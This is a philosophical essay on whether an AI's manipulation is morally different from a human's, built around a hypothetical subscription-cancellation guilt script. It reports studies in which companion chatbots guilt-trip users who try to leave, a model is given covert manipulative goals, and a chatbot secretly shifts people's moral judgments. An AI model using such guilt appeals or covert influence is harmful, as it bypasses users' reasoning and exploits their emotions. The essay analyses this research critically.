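# Is manipulation by AI morally different from the same manipulation by a human?

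## What manipulation is and when it is wrong

Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, by pressure or by bypassing the target's reasoning, and it differs from both rational persuasion and coercion. Almost everyone can give examples of it, but philosophers still dispute the exact definition. The first philosophical papers on the meaning of the word date only from the 1970s, according to Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025). Chatbots have since raised the question of whether the same manipulative tactic is equally wrong when a chatbot uses it and when a person does. According to the parity argument it is, because the tactic is the same. Critics reply that manipulation by an AI system is worse because the system can influence millions of people at once, never tires and has nothing to lose.

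The comparison already applies to AI companion apps, which offer people an artificial friend or partner to talk to. Some of their chatbots answer a goodbye with an appeal to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps. They ran 200 short conversations on each app, with a language model writing the user's side, and ended each one with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye contained a tactic the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, a wellness service, produced no such replies, so companion chatbots do not have to behave this way.

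A chatbot runs on a language model. The model's developer first trains it on a large collection of text, from which it learns patterns of language and fact, and then with feedback that rewards the kinds of reply people prefer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that one company may build a customer service chatbot on another company's model. The company that puts the system to use is its deployer, and it sets the goal through written instructions. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the instruction casts the model as a maths tutor. Developers can limit what deployers' instructions achieve. OpenAI, for example, has hard rules that no deployer can override, which it describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

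### Persuasion, coercion and the ground between

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines two people who both want Valerie's money. A mugger demands her money or her life, while a charity worker gives her what he believes are moral reasons to donate. The mugger is using coercion, which is influence by force or by threats that leave no reasonable alternative. The charity worker is using rational persuasion, which is influence by offering what one believes are good reasons and true evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's own scrutiny.

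Much everyday influence fits neither description. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that is the main survey of the field, opens with a man named Irving who wants a woman named Tonya to change her plans. He has failed to persuade her with reasons and is unwilling to use force. He might make her feel guilty for wanting what she wants. He might gaslight her, making her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. He might nag. Or he might misdirect her by focusing her attention on a part of her plan that frightens her and stoking that fear.

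These tactics differ in whether they must be hidden. Gaslighting depends on Tonya's failing to notice what Irving is doing, but nagging is hard to miss, and *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) points out that a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it. In every case, though, Tonya can reasonably refuse, which she could not do with a gun to her head, and Irving has stopped trying to persuade her on the merits.

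The borders are blurry, though, and words alone do not determine them. Cohen gives the example of a partner who says, "Take that job or I will leave you." Depending on the couple, this can be a fair reminder of the consequences of refusing, or pressure, or intimidation. The strength of the pressure does not settle the matter either. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who offers you a million dollars for them to amuse himself. The offer may be harder to resist, but people call only the threat coercion. So if the transcripts of a human and a chatbot match, that is good evidence, but not quite proof, that they used the same tactic.

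Writers also use the word "persuasion" differently. Akbulut and colleagues use it for any influence directed at someone's beliefs or behaviour, which makes manipulation one kind of persuasion. They call the contrasting kind "rational" persuasion.

### Two questions for any theory

A theory of manipulation has to explain which influences are manipulative and, when manipulation is wrong, what makes it wrong. Noggle calls these the identification question and the evaluation question.

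A quick definition of manipulation is any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. This is too broad. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes to attract his companion without giving her any reason to be attracted, and he coerces nobody, yet Todd expects many people to resist calling him a manipulator. Graphic warnings about smoking raise the same difficulty. The broad definition also makes it harder to say when manipulation is wrong. If it is correct and manipulation is always wrong, then wearing cologne on a date is wrong, as is every other influence except rational persuasion. Noggle thinks few people would accept that.

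Some of the more careful accounts define manipulation by what it does to the target. They describe it as influence that bypasses or undermines reason, as trickery, as pressure, or as either trickery or pressure. Others define it by the manipulator's intentions or carelessness, and a minority of philosophers doubt that any definition will cover all the cases. To explain what makes manipulation wrong, philosophers have appealed to harm, to the loss of autonomy (a person's control over her own choices), and to the insult of operating a person like a device. Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives both a Kantian objection, that manipulation fails to respect people's agency and dignity, and a welfarist one, that it displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake.

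Most philosophers don't define manipulation as wrongful influence, although that would settle both what manipulation is and when it is wrong. Jongepier and Klenk report a good reason from the philosopher Allen Wood. People explain what is wrong with, say, a social media platform by calling it manipulative, and if "manipulative" already meant "wrongful", the explanation would be nearly empty. The definition would be especially unhelpful for comparing humans with machines. Anyone who doubted that a chatbot's guilt trip was wrong would have to deny that it was manipulation, and the dispute would then be about the meaning of a word.

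### Degrees of wrongness

Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who must find it before it explodes. He manipulates her into telling him where it is. Noggle uses this case to separate three views on whether Irving did wrong.

On the absolute view, manipulation is always wrong, even when it would save a city from a bomb. Todd suggests that this view might appeal to Kantians who believe that one must never treat a person merely as a means, and that manipulation always does so. Noggle finds the view as unappealing as Kant's ban on lying, and the bomb case makes it hard to disagree with him.

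A less extreme view is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. On this view, Irving had a moral reason not to manipulate Tonya, but the lives at stake were a stronger reason to do it. Others hold that manipulation is only presumptively wrong (often called "prima facie" wrong in the literature). On this view, circumstances can defeat the presumption against manipulation, and in Irving's case they do, so there is no remaining wrong for the saved lives to outweigh.

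Both of these views permit Irving to manipulate Tonya. Noggle distinguishes them by supposing that Irving could get the location out of her without manipulating her or doing anything comparably bad. That alternative would be morally better if manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, but Irving has no moral reason to prefer it if the presumption against manipulation has lapsed.

The philosopher Marcia Baron has defended a version of a view that combines the two. In some settings the presumption that manipulation is wrong lapses, as when an athlete feints or a play works on its audience's feelings. Where it does not lapse, the wrong is pro tanto, so something weightier can outweigh it. This position seems the most sensible because it explains why Irving should prefer honest means if he has them, without requiring a footballer to justify a feint.

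In the forthcoming *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation as such is not even pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, whether deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also denies that it is bad at its core, since it serves as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another. Much here depends on how broadly he defines manipulation. As Noggle observes, Cohen counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go smoothly. A reader who reserves the word for guilt trips, gaslighting and the like can accept most of what Cohen says about tact and still think there is a presumption against manipulating people.

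The pro tanto idea is the useful one for comparing humans with AI. Two acts can be equally wrong pro tanto but only one wrong on balance, because the other has a good enough purpose. Suppose a chatbot guilt-trips a patient into taking a medicine she badly needs, and a salesman guilt-trips her into buying a mattress. If the salesman's act seems worse, the difference in purpose could explain why, so a fair comparison of humans and AI has to hold the purpose fixed.

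### The act, the agent and the outcome

In Todd's version of the presumption, a person may manipulate someone only with an excuse or a justification. A justification, such as the bomb, affects whether the act was wrong on balance. An excuse leaves the act wrong but affects whether the agent deserves blame for it.

Noggle allows that childhood and some personality disorders may reduce the blame for manipulative behaviour, but he finds it counterintuitive that children cannot act manipulatively. A six-year-old who sulks until her grandparents give in has manipulated them, though they do not hold it against her as they would against a colleague.

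Many people doubt that a chatbot can deserve blame for anything. Even if they are right, the chatbot's guilt trip may still be wrong, as in the child's case. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because the child wants something, while a chatbot may not have the intention that some accounts of manipulation require. Jongepier and Klenk note that the connection with blame itself lends support to such accounts. If manipulation is always a reason for praise or blame, and only beings that can form intentions can be praised or blamed, then perhaps only such beings can manipulate. So although whether an act is wrong and whether the agent is to blame are separate questions, a theory of manipulation may connect them.

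An act of manipulation is also distinct from its outcome. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which is damage from what the person then believes or does. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm but may not lead to outcome harm. In one of Noggle's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She is better off for it, but it seems that he should have found an honest way to help her if he could. This suggests that the good result did not remove everything that was wrong with the act.

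Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, in which they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and, in one condition, explicitly told it to use manipulative techniques. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed what people believed or did. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to estimate the harm they cause, and the absence of visible harm doesn't prove that the messages weren't manipulative.

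De Freitas and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. In one of their experiments, people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Some received a polite farewell and stayed for another 16 seconds on average. With others, the chatbot pleaded that it existed solely for them and needed them, and they stayed for 42 seconds. Feelings of guilt did not explain the difference, perhaps because people had little to feel guilty about after such a short acquaintance. Guilt might have more effect on someone who had used a companion for several months. Someone who judged the plea by its outcome alone could object only to the extra 26 seconds or so. But the process was still a groundless appeal to guilt, whether or not guilt kept anyone there.

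The three verdicts differ in the interrogation case. The outcome was good, and Irving deserves no blame and perhaps some thanks, but on the pro tanto view there was still something wrong with what he did to Tonya. If a chatbot had used the same tactics on her, the city would be just as safe, but the blame, if there is any, may have to go to someone outside the room. Defenders and critics of the parity argument disagree about whether the wrong done to Tonya would also be the same.

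## The argument that the source makes no difference

People rely on the parity argument more often than they state it in full, so the version below is a reconstruction and not any one philosopher's wording.

1. How wrong an act of manipulation is depends on certain features of the act, such as what it does to the target's reasoning, what it is for and what comes of it.
2. When a human and an AI system use the same tactic for the same purpose and with the same effect, their acts share all of those features.
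3. So the two acts are equally wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but which premise critics reject depends on what counts as one of the "certain features". If the features include only what happens to the target and why, premise 2 is nearly trivial, and critics will object that premise 1 leaves something out. If they include everything that could matter, nobody can object to premise 1, and critics will say that premise 2 is false because the human and the AI differ in at least one of them. In both cases, the disagreement is about whether anything about the sender should count.

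In some cases, facts about the manipulator make a moral difference. A guilt trip from a mother can be worse than the same words from a stranger, because the mother is exploiting her daughter's love for her. The parity argument is consistent with this. It depends only on the narrower claim that whether the manipulator is a human or a machine makes no difference in itself when the relationship, the purpose and other factors are the same.

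Many definitions of manipulation make this claim look plausible because they don't specify what kind of thing the manipulator is. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (2025), the philosopher Robin McKenna describes manipulation as an attempt to influence people through communication in a way that circumvents their freedom. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, and applies this definition to AI systems. Kenton and colleagues say in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) that whether a language model's message is manipulative depends partly on how the human responds to it. Guilt-tripping is one of their examples of manipulation.

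*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects to AI manipulation because it disrespects autonomy and causes harm, and people raise the same objections to human manipulation. But a feature can affect how wrong an act is without being part of the act's definition. For example, the definition of theft doesn't mention whether the victim is poor, but stealing from a poor person is worse.

### The cancellation case

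Ruth and Clara each pay £12 a month for an online Spanish course, and both open the company's chat window to cancel. Both see an accurate notice that either an employee or a chatbot may answer. Ruth gets an employee and Clara gets a chatbot. The company has given both the same script of six messages to send, in order, to anyone who wants to leave.

The messages first remind the customer that she promised herself she would speak Spanish by the summer. They then ask whether she often gives up on things, mention how hard her teachers have worked, and tell her that her study group will feel let down. The fifth asks how she will explain herself to the group, and the sixth asks whether she is really sure. Both women can cancel at any point, so nobody has coerced them. But both feel ashamed, keep the subscription and cancel three months later, after paying another £36.

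None of the six messages mentions the sender's own feelings. A fair comparison needs messages that are equally true or equally false whoever sends them, and claims about feelings may not be. "I'll be so sad if you go" might be true when an employee types it, but a chatbot that sent it would probably be lying as well as trying to make the user feel guilty. Some of the companion chatbots that De Freitas and colleagues audited did something similar by implying that they would be hurt if the user left.

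The company also chose the messages and knows what they are for. This leaves out cases where an AI system manipulates people although its designers never intended it to. Carroll, Chan and colleagues set out to define and measure this kind of manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023).

The parity argument is most appealing from the customer's side. Suppose Ruth and Clara both write to complain. Neither knows whether she dealt with a person or a chatbot, but each can say that the company made her ashamed of a reasonable decision and got £36 out of it. The company would not answer Clara's complaint by telling her it was only the chatbot, or Ruth's by telling her it was only Dave.

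The letters are good evidence for parity, but they describe only what the customers could see in the chat. On learning the truth, Ruth might find it worse that another human being saw that she was uncomfortable and carried on to the sixth message, while Clara might find it worse that nobody was there at all. A defender of parity can say that these are feelings about the sender and not further injuries. That may be right, but the defender needs to argue for it.

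### Acts, practices and rules

"Equally wrong" can express three separate claims, one about the single guilt trip, one about the company's whole way of treating customers who want to leave, and one, more loosely, about what the law and professional codes should forbid.

Parity about acts is the claim that what the chatbot did to Clara was as wrong as what the employee did to Ruth. Parity about practices is the claim that using a chatbot to guilt-trip customers, at the scale it actually happens, is as wrong as having staff do it. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second simply because a chatbot handles far more customers in a day. Parity about rules is the claim that the same rules should apply to both.

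Two acts can be equally wrong even if different rules apply to them, because how strict a rule is and how bad it is to break it can vary separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn that suggests this. The rule against entering your home without permission is looser for the police, who may do so in circumstances where your neighbours may not. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour.

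Some rules for AI are already stricter than the ones people apply to each other. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), sets standards of honesty well above those in many ordinary views of human ethics. Many people think it is fine to say you love a present you dislike, but Claude is not supposed to tell even white lies like that. Anthropic's reasons include safety and the health of the information that everyone relies on. Neither reason implies that a white lie from Claude wrongs the listener more than the same lie from a person. The philosopher Christian Tarsney also argues for stricter standards for AI, but one could agree with him about the rules and still think that the same act of manipulation is equally wrong whether an AI or a human commits it.

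### Two ways to resist

A critic of parity about acts can say that the chatbot lacks something morally relevant that the employee has, most obviously intention. The employee knows what the six messages are for. But McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, notes that many people find it reasonable to think AI systems have no mental states, and so no intentions. If manipulation requires an intention, the chatbot did not manipulate Clara.

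This objection makes the chatbot's part less wrong than the employee's, whereas most people who reject parity think that manipulation by AI is worse. It also overlooks the company. McKenna's own solution, for persuasion, is to treat AI as a technology that people use to persuade, like radio or television, so that the intentions belong to whoever supplies it. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) raises the similar possibility that when people say an algorithm is manipulating them, they may mean its designers or the companies that employ those designers. On this reading, the company manipulated both women, and the only difference is that Ruth can also be angry with the employee.

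The other way to resist the argument is to say that facts outside the conversation also matter. Lachman (2026) writes that the same persuasive techniques can empower or exploit people, depending on who controls the system, what they want and whether they have meaningful consent. That seems right, but the cancellation case keeps all these factors the same, so they can't explain why Clara's treatment would be worse than Ruth's, and the critic has to point to some other difference.

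Several differences between AI and human manipulators might matter morally. Esposito and colleagues, in the Gulf Times' *The Threat of Persuasive AI* (2024), observe that a company's chatbot takes essentially no risk when it tries to convince someone and is very unlikely to be persuaded in return. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, grant that human manipulation can be as bad as technological manipulation, or worse. But they think people usually know which human manipulated them and roughly how to respond, whereas online manipulation tends to leave them confused, powerless or tired of it all. They treat personalisation and opacity as "aggravating factors".

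The critic still has to explain how each such feature makes the act itself worse. Clara read six messages, and it is not obvious that sending them to her was worse because the sender had nothing to lose. The feature might instead be a reason to condemn or regulate the company's whole practice.

### What one pair of cases can prove

The cancellation case uses a common method in moral philosophy, comparing two cases that differ in only one respect to see whether they seem to differ morally. James Rachels used it in 1975 to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Most people find it hard to see a moral difference between the two men.

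Other pairs give the opposite result. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Fiona Woollard imagines a rescue worker driving two patients to hospital. If a boulder is rolling towards a man, and stopping to free him would cost the patients their lives, she may drive on, but if the boulder is blocking the road, she may not push it onto him to get past. The only difference again seems to be between allowing harm and doing it, but here it matters a great deal.

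*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticizes an assumption behind the method, that a factor which makes a moral difference anywhere must make the same difference everywhere. This would be true if each factor added a fixed amount to the wrongness of an act, but Kagan saw no reason why factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives an example based on Kant, in which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous but worse if the person is vicious, so it doesn't contribute a fixed amount of value.

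Brown also shows that the simplest version of the assumption implies that nothing has any value. On this version, the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values, so v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y). If Y is X itself, then "X and X" is just X, so v(X) = 2v(X), which is possible only if v(X) is zero. The same goes for every other fact. Brown thinks that adding values is harmless if one avoids counting the overlap between facts twice, but the repaired version no longer supports the kind of argument that Rachels made.

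The source could make no difference in Ruth's and Clara's cases and still matter in others. Suppose the wrongness of a guilt trip is T + S × M, where T is how bad the tactic is, S is 0 for a human sender and 1 for an AI, and M is the number of months the target has been confiding in the sender. Ruth and Clara had never met their senders, so M is 0 and both acts score T. After a year with a companion app, M is 12, and the AI's guilt trip scores T + 12 while a human friend's still scores T. The formula is invented, and a real friend may well be more to blame than an app. But nothing in the cancellation case rules the formula out, and the situation it describes is realistic. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expect that increasingly humanlike AI systems may form lasting relationships with their users and become more persuasive as a result.

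The parity argument for Ruth and Clara survives Kagan's objection. If their cases share every feature that counts, they are equally wrong however those features combine. But given the objection, we can't conclude from this pair that the source never matters. Likewise, if the companion app's guilt trip is worse than a friend's, it doesn't follow that the chatbot's treatment of Clara was worse than the employee's treatment of Ruth.

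There are also reasons to be cautious about the verdict on this pair. Richard Trammell, whom Woollard quotes, remarks that two wines may be different even if they taste alike when mixed with green persimmon juice. Similarly, the six messages may be so shameless that they hide a small moral difference between the cases. The cases may also be less alike than they seem. Scott Hill objects to Rachels that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. The employee, likewise, could have stopped after the third message, but it is doubtful that the chatbot had the same freedom. That may be a reason to blame the employee more without making what happened to Ruth any worse.

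Readers' opinions of chatbots in general may also affect how they judge the case. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants read about an assistant described as either a personal assistant or an AI-based chatbot, then judged both that assistant and others of its kind. According to the paper's subtitle, people "Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". If so, someone who feels that Clara had the worse experience may partly be reacting to other chatbots. Even a reaction that everyone shared would establish only that people treat the difference as important, as Woollard says of the doing and allowing cases, and not that it is important.

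### Persuasive AI and older kinds of persuasion

McKenna comes close to arguing that the source makes no difference, but about persuasion rather than manipulation. The paper deliberately takes a favourable case, in which the companies behind the chatbots offer real arguments for conclusions they want people to accept. McKenna sees no reason to trust AI less than people in general, since chatbots make things up but people also lie and get things wrong. How a chatbot compares with a human source depends a lot on the human. On the fall of Gaddafi, a chatbot is a worse source than an exceptionally well-informed friend but a better one than a badly informed friend.

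McKenna does think persuasive AI is worrying, but for roughly the same reasons people already worry about a few technology companies controlling what everyone sees online. The main concerns are how cheaply AI's owners can produce persuasion in bulk and who those owners are. McKenna doesn't think AI has a new power over the mind. In one of the studies behind this view, messages by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, changed opinions on subjects such as carbon taxes and assault weapons about as much as messages written by people. In another, the later GPT-4 was as persuasive as human debaters when neither side knew anything about the other.

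Those models are old now, and later evidence is less reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Further training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (The Star, 2025) reports that chatbots were ten times as effective as television adverts and other traditional media at changing people's opinion of a candidate. This doesn't show that chatbots beat people by the same margin, because the comparison didn't include human conversation. A commentary in *Science* on political persuasion by artificial intelligence judged the models effective but not extraordinary.

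McKenna suspects that AI may never be much more persuasive than people, because humans are naturally wary of being talked into things. Ari Deller, in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), expects AI to far exceed human persuaders within our lifetimes. If Deller is right, a company that switches from staff to chatbots will keep more customers who wanted to leave, and so do more damage. But the comparison between Ruth and Clara would not change, since both of them gave in.

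Parity is also easier to accept for arguments than for guilt trips. Someone with the right knowledge can check an argument for higher taxes without knowing who wrote it. The six messages contain no argument to check. If they work, it is because the customer comes to feel that she owes somebody something, so whether anybody is there could make a difference.

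## What manipulation does to its target

Many philosophers define manipulation by what it does to its target. The influence escapes her notice, leads her into a mistake, or makes refusing so uncomfortable that she gives in. If such a definition is right, the facts about Ruth and Clara should be enough to judge the six messages, regardless of who typed them. This mostly holds, but several of these definitions also include a word like "intentionally" or "attempt", which sets a condition on the sender that a chatbot may not meet.

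### Influence the target does not notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily notice it by asking herself what was affecting her. They think this is why people feel "played" when they discover the manipulation. Unlike the victim of a mugging, who knew at the time why she was handing over her purse, the victim of manipulation finds out later that she had misunderstood her own motives.

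Whether the company manipulated Ruth and Clara in this sense depends on how much they noticed. The first message, about speaking Spanish by the summer, could pass for a friendly reminder. Few adults would miss the purpose of the fifth, which asks how they will explain themselves to their study group. Both women read the same words in the same window without knowing who was answering, so the company probably manipulated both of them or neither.

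Susser and colleagues do think technology is especially good at hiding influence. People stop noticing a device once they are used to it, as someone reading a message on her phone pays attention to the message and not the phone. That is a reason to worry more about chat windows than about conversations in person, but Ruth was using a chat window too, so it doesn't distinguish a chatbot from an employee who types.

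One example from Susser and colleagues resembles the cancellation case. When Uber drivers tried to leave the app, it reminded them of their progress towards an earnings goal. Susser and colleagues do not insist that this was manipulation, since many drivers probably understood what the app was doing. If a dispatcher had phoned with the same reminder, whether it was manipulation would still depend on whether the driver understood what the dispatcher was doing.

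Nagging and guilt trips can work on people who recognise them, which is a problem for the definition. Noggle (2021) makes this objection in *Manipulation in Politics* and also cites peer pressure.

Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases the person using guilt has usually tried to hide what he is doing and failed. People may fairly call him manipulative because he keeps trying to manipulate, but he succeeds only if his target is unaware of it. Once she knows about an influence, they argue, she can take it into account like any other. That seems right about a salesman whose flattery is too obvious, but it is less convincing about shame. Ruth can recognise the fifth message as a guilt trip, resent it and still dread facing her study group. If that dread keeps her paying, the company has got what it wanted without hiding anything.

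Another proposal, from Radim Belohrad, is that manipulation requires hiding only the manipulator's real purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone makes no secret of what she wants. The company's interest in keeping customers is also obvious to anyone who tries to leave.

### Trickery and mistakes

On the trickery account, manipulation gets someone into a faulty state of mind, which can happen even when she sees that another person is trying to influence her. In Anne Barnhill's version, the manipulator directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest. A belief falls short when it is false, and an emotion when it does not suit the situation. Iago causes both failures in Othello by giving him false beliefs about his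 wife and making him jealous when she has done nothing to deserve it.

The cancellation case fits this account well. Cancelling the subscription is reasonable, but Clara and Ruth both end up ashamed of it, and their shame is equally unwarranted.

This could change if the messages asked Ruth to feel sorry for the sender. An employee who will miss a bonus if she leaves has a small claim on her sympathy, so a little guilt might be fitting. A chatbot has no wages and, it is usually assumed, no feelings, so any guilt on its behalf is a mistake. When a companion app implies that leaving will hurt it, the trickery account therefore gives stronger grounds to condemn the plea than if a lonely friend had made it, because the user's guilt would be mistaken. Much the same would apply to a friend who was only pretending to be hurt.

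Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whose standards make a state of mind faulty. If the standards are objective, the sender's opinion of the customer's shame is irrelevant, and the same verdict applies to both acts. But Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers reasons they know to be bad, disguised as good ones. According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Noggle's earlier account has a similar condition, that the manipulator intentionally moves the target's attitudes away from norms the manipulator endorses. If a chatbot endorses nothing, it cannot manipulate anyone in this sense. Oddly, the employee did not manipulate Ruth either if he sincerely believed that people who give up on Spanish ought to be ashamed, even though she read the same words and felt the same shame.

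Trickery can't explain all manipulation, because some manipulation seems to involve no faulty state of mind. Suppose your brother says he will sulk all weekend if you go home early, and he means it. You believe him, correctly, and you stay. This is emotional blackmail, which most people would call manipulation, but he hasn't tricked you.

In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to cover such cases with a single definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his "Mistake Account" as the view that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind, like Othello's jealousy, or akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment about what is best. An example of akrasia is staying because you can't face someone's sulking, even though you know you should go home.

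Ruth might have made either mistake. The messages may have convinced her that leaving would be shameful, or she may have still thought she should cancel but given in because the conversation had become so unpleasant. The same goes for Clara. As summarized here, the account doesn't require the sender to intend anything. If the account is correct, it is probably the best definition for a defender of parity.

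People who yield to pressure may not always be akratic, or acting against their own better judgment (the encyclopedia refers readers to Cohen on this point). Suppose Ruth decides that £12 is a fair price for ending an unpleasant chat and that she will cancel by letter next month. She has considered how unpleasant it would be to hold out, and she thinks giving in is best. Parents who buy a nagging child an ice cream to get some peace often reason this way. Noggle could say that the child has only made refusing more unpleasant and hasn't manipulated anyone, but nagging normally works that way, and it is one of the standard examples of manipulation.

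### Pressure

If discomfort is what makes the target comply, it may be simpler to define manipulation by the discomfort. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes it clear that a patient's refusal to take a drug would be upsetting. The patient is not convinced that taking it is the best course but agrees in order to stay on good terms. Refusing would be awkward, whereas coercion makes refusing overwhelmingly difficult. They count cases like this, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

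The six messages are manipulative by this measure because each makes leaving a little more awkward. Both women felt the awkwardness and gave in, so the verdict on the two acts is again the same.

Outside the example the pressure may well differ, though not in the direction that critics of AI would expect. The doctor's displeasure matters because the patient wants the doctor's goodwill. Most people want nothing of the kind from a company's chatbot, and some would find it easier to ignore than an employee who is waiting for an answer. If so, the employee exerts more pressure with the same script, and the pressure account makes the human's guilt trip the worse one. (A chatbot that never stopped asking might make up the difference.)

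Pressure is not necessary for manipulation. Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him when he drops a handkerchief where it will feed Othello's suspicions. Most defenders of the account therefore claim only that pressure short of coercion is enough to make an influence manipulative. Even that looks too strong. A friend who tells you truthfully that she will be very disappointed if you miss her wedding makes it harder to stay away, but hardly anyone would call her manipulative.

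Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper contains an amendment that would help with the wedding case. He suggests that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. In its second message, the company asks whether the customer often gives up on things, which looks like an attempt to find such a weakness. But the amendment requires the sender to suppose that the weakness exists, so it is another condition on the sender.

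Some philosophers accept both accounts and define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This definition covers more of the examples but doesn't explain what the two have in common. That gap hardly matters for the comparison between Ruth and Clara, because if the two acts match in both trickery and pressure, they match on the combined definition.

The cancellation case meets the conditions about intention, because the company wrote the script to shame people into staying. It would be harder to say this if the company had told a chatbot only to keep customers, and the chatbot had learned by trial and error to shame them. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* avoids the problem by starting with the victim. On this view, manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains in the relevant way, and technology can make injustice possible whether or not it has intentions. Clara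 could then be a victim of manipulation even if nobody had meant to manipulate her. A critic of parity will ask whether the injustice to her was as great as the one to Ruth, which is close to the question they started with.

### Harm to the outcome and harm to the process

One explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it harms people. Ruth and Clara each lost £36 and felt ashamed for no good reason, so on this explanation the two acts are equally wrong. If Ruth suffered more because a person had watched her squirm, the employee's act would be worse, but because of the extra suffering, not because a human caused it.

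Harm can't be the only thing wrong with manipulation, as the case of Tonya and her abusive partner suggested. Suppose the messages shamed a third customer, Nadia, into staying, and she was speaking good Spanish by August. She might still object to how the company kept her as a customer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target.

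Susser and colleagues would say the company harmed Nadia's decision-making even though it improved her Spanish. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes one day for no reason he can find. He would be happy to lose it, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had happened.

In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, Nadia suffered process harm without outcome harm. A fourth customer, Meera, is a harder case. She reads all six messages, feels nothing and cancels. Akbulut and colleagues think that attempts at manipulation can harm people even if they have no impact, but it is difficult to say what damage the messages did to Meera's reasoning. It seems more natural to say that the company tried to damage it and failed. The attempt may still be wrong, but a theory based only on effects on the target will not account for that wrong.

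The same difficulty limits what their experiments can show about harm. In the nine studies, people in Britain, the US and India first rated their view on a matter of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns each way, while a control group read information cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards everyone rated their view again and had the chance to act on it, in one task by committing money. When the researchers did not ask the model to use manipulative techniques, they told it not to deceive anyone.

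Akbulut and colleagues estimated process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and outcome harm by measuring how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Both measures are rough. The count did not consistently predict success, and it covers only what the model sent, so Meera's six messages would score as high as Clara's. The outcome measure includes people whom the model convinced with good points, as the researchers acknowledge.

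Nobody in these studies talked to a human persuader, so the studies can't show whether a person using the same techniques would have done more or less damage. But if the number of manipulative messages is a poor guide to their effect, the same transcript does not guarantee the same effect. The parity argument therefore has to stipulate that both the transcript and the effect are the same, as the cancellation case does.

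Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a less obvious kind of influence. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half the rounds the chatbot made small talk, and in the other half it discussed the act while posing as neutral. For those discussions, it had secret instructions to raise ratings below five and lower ratings above five. The low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4, and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 6.8.

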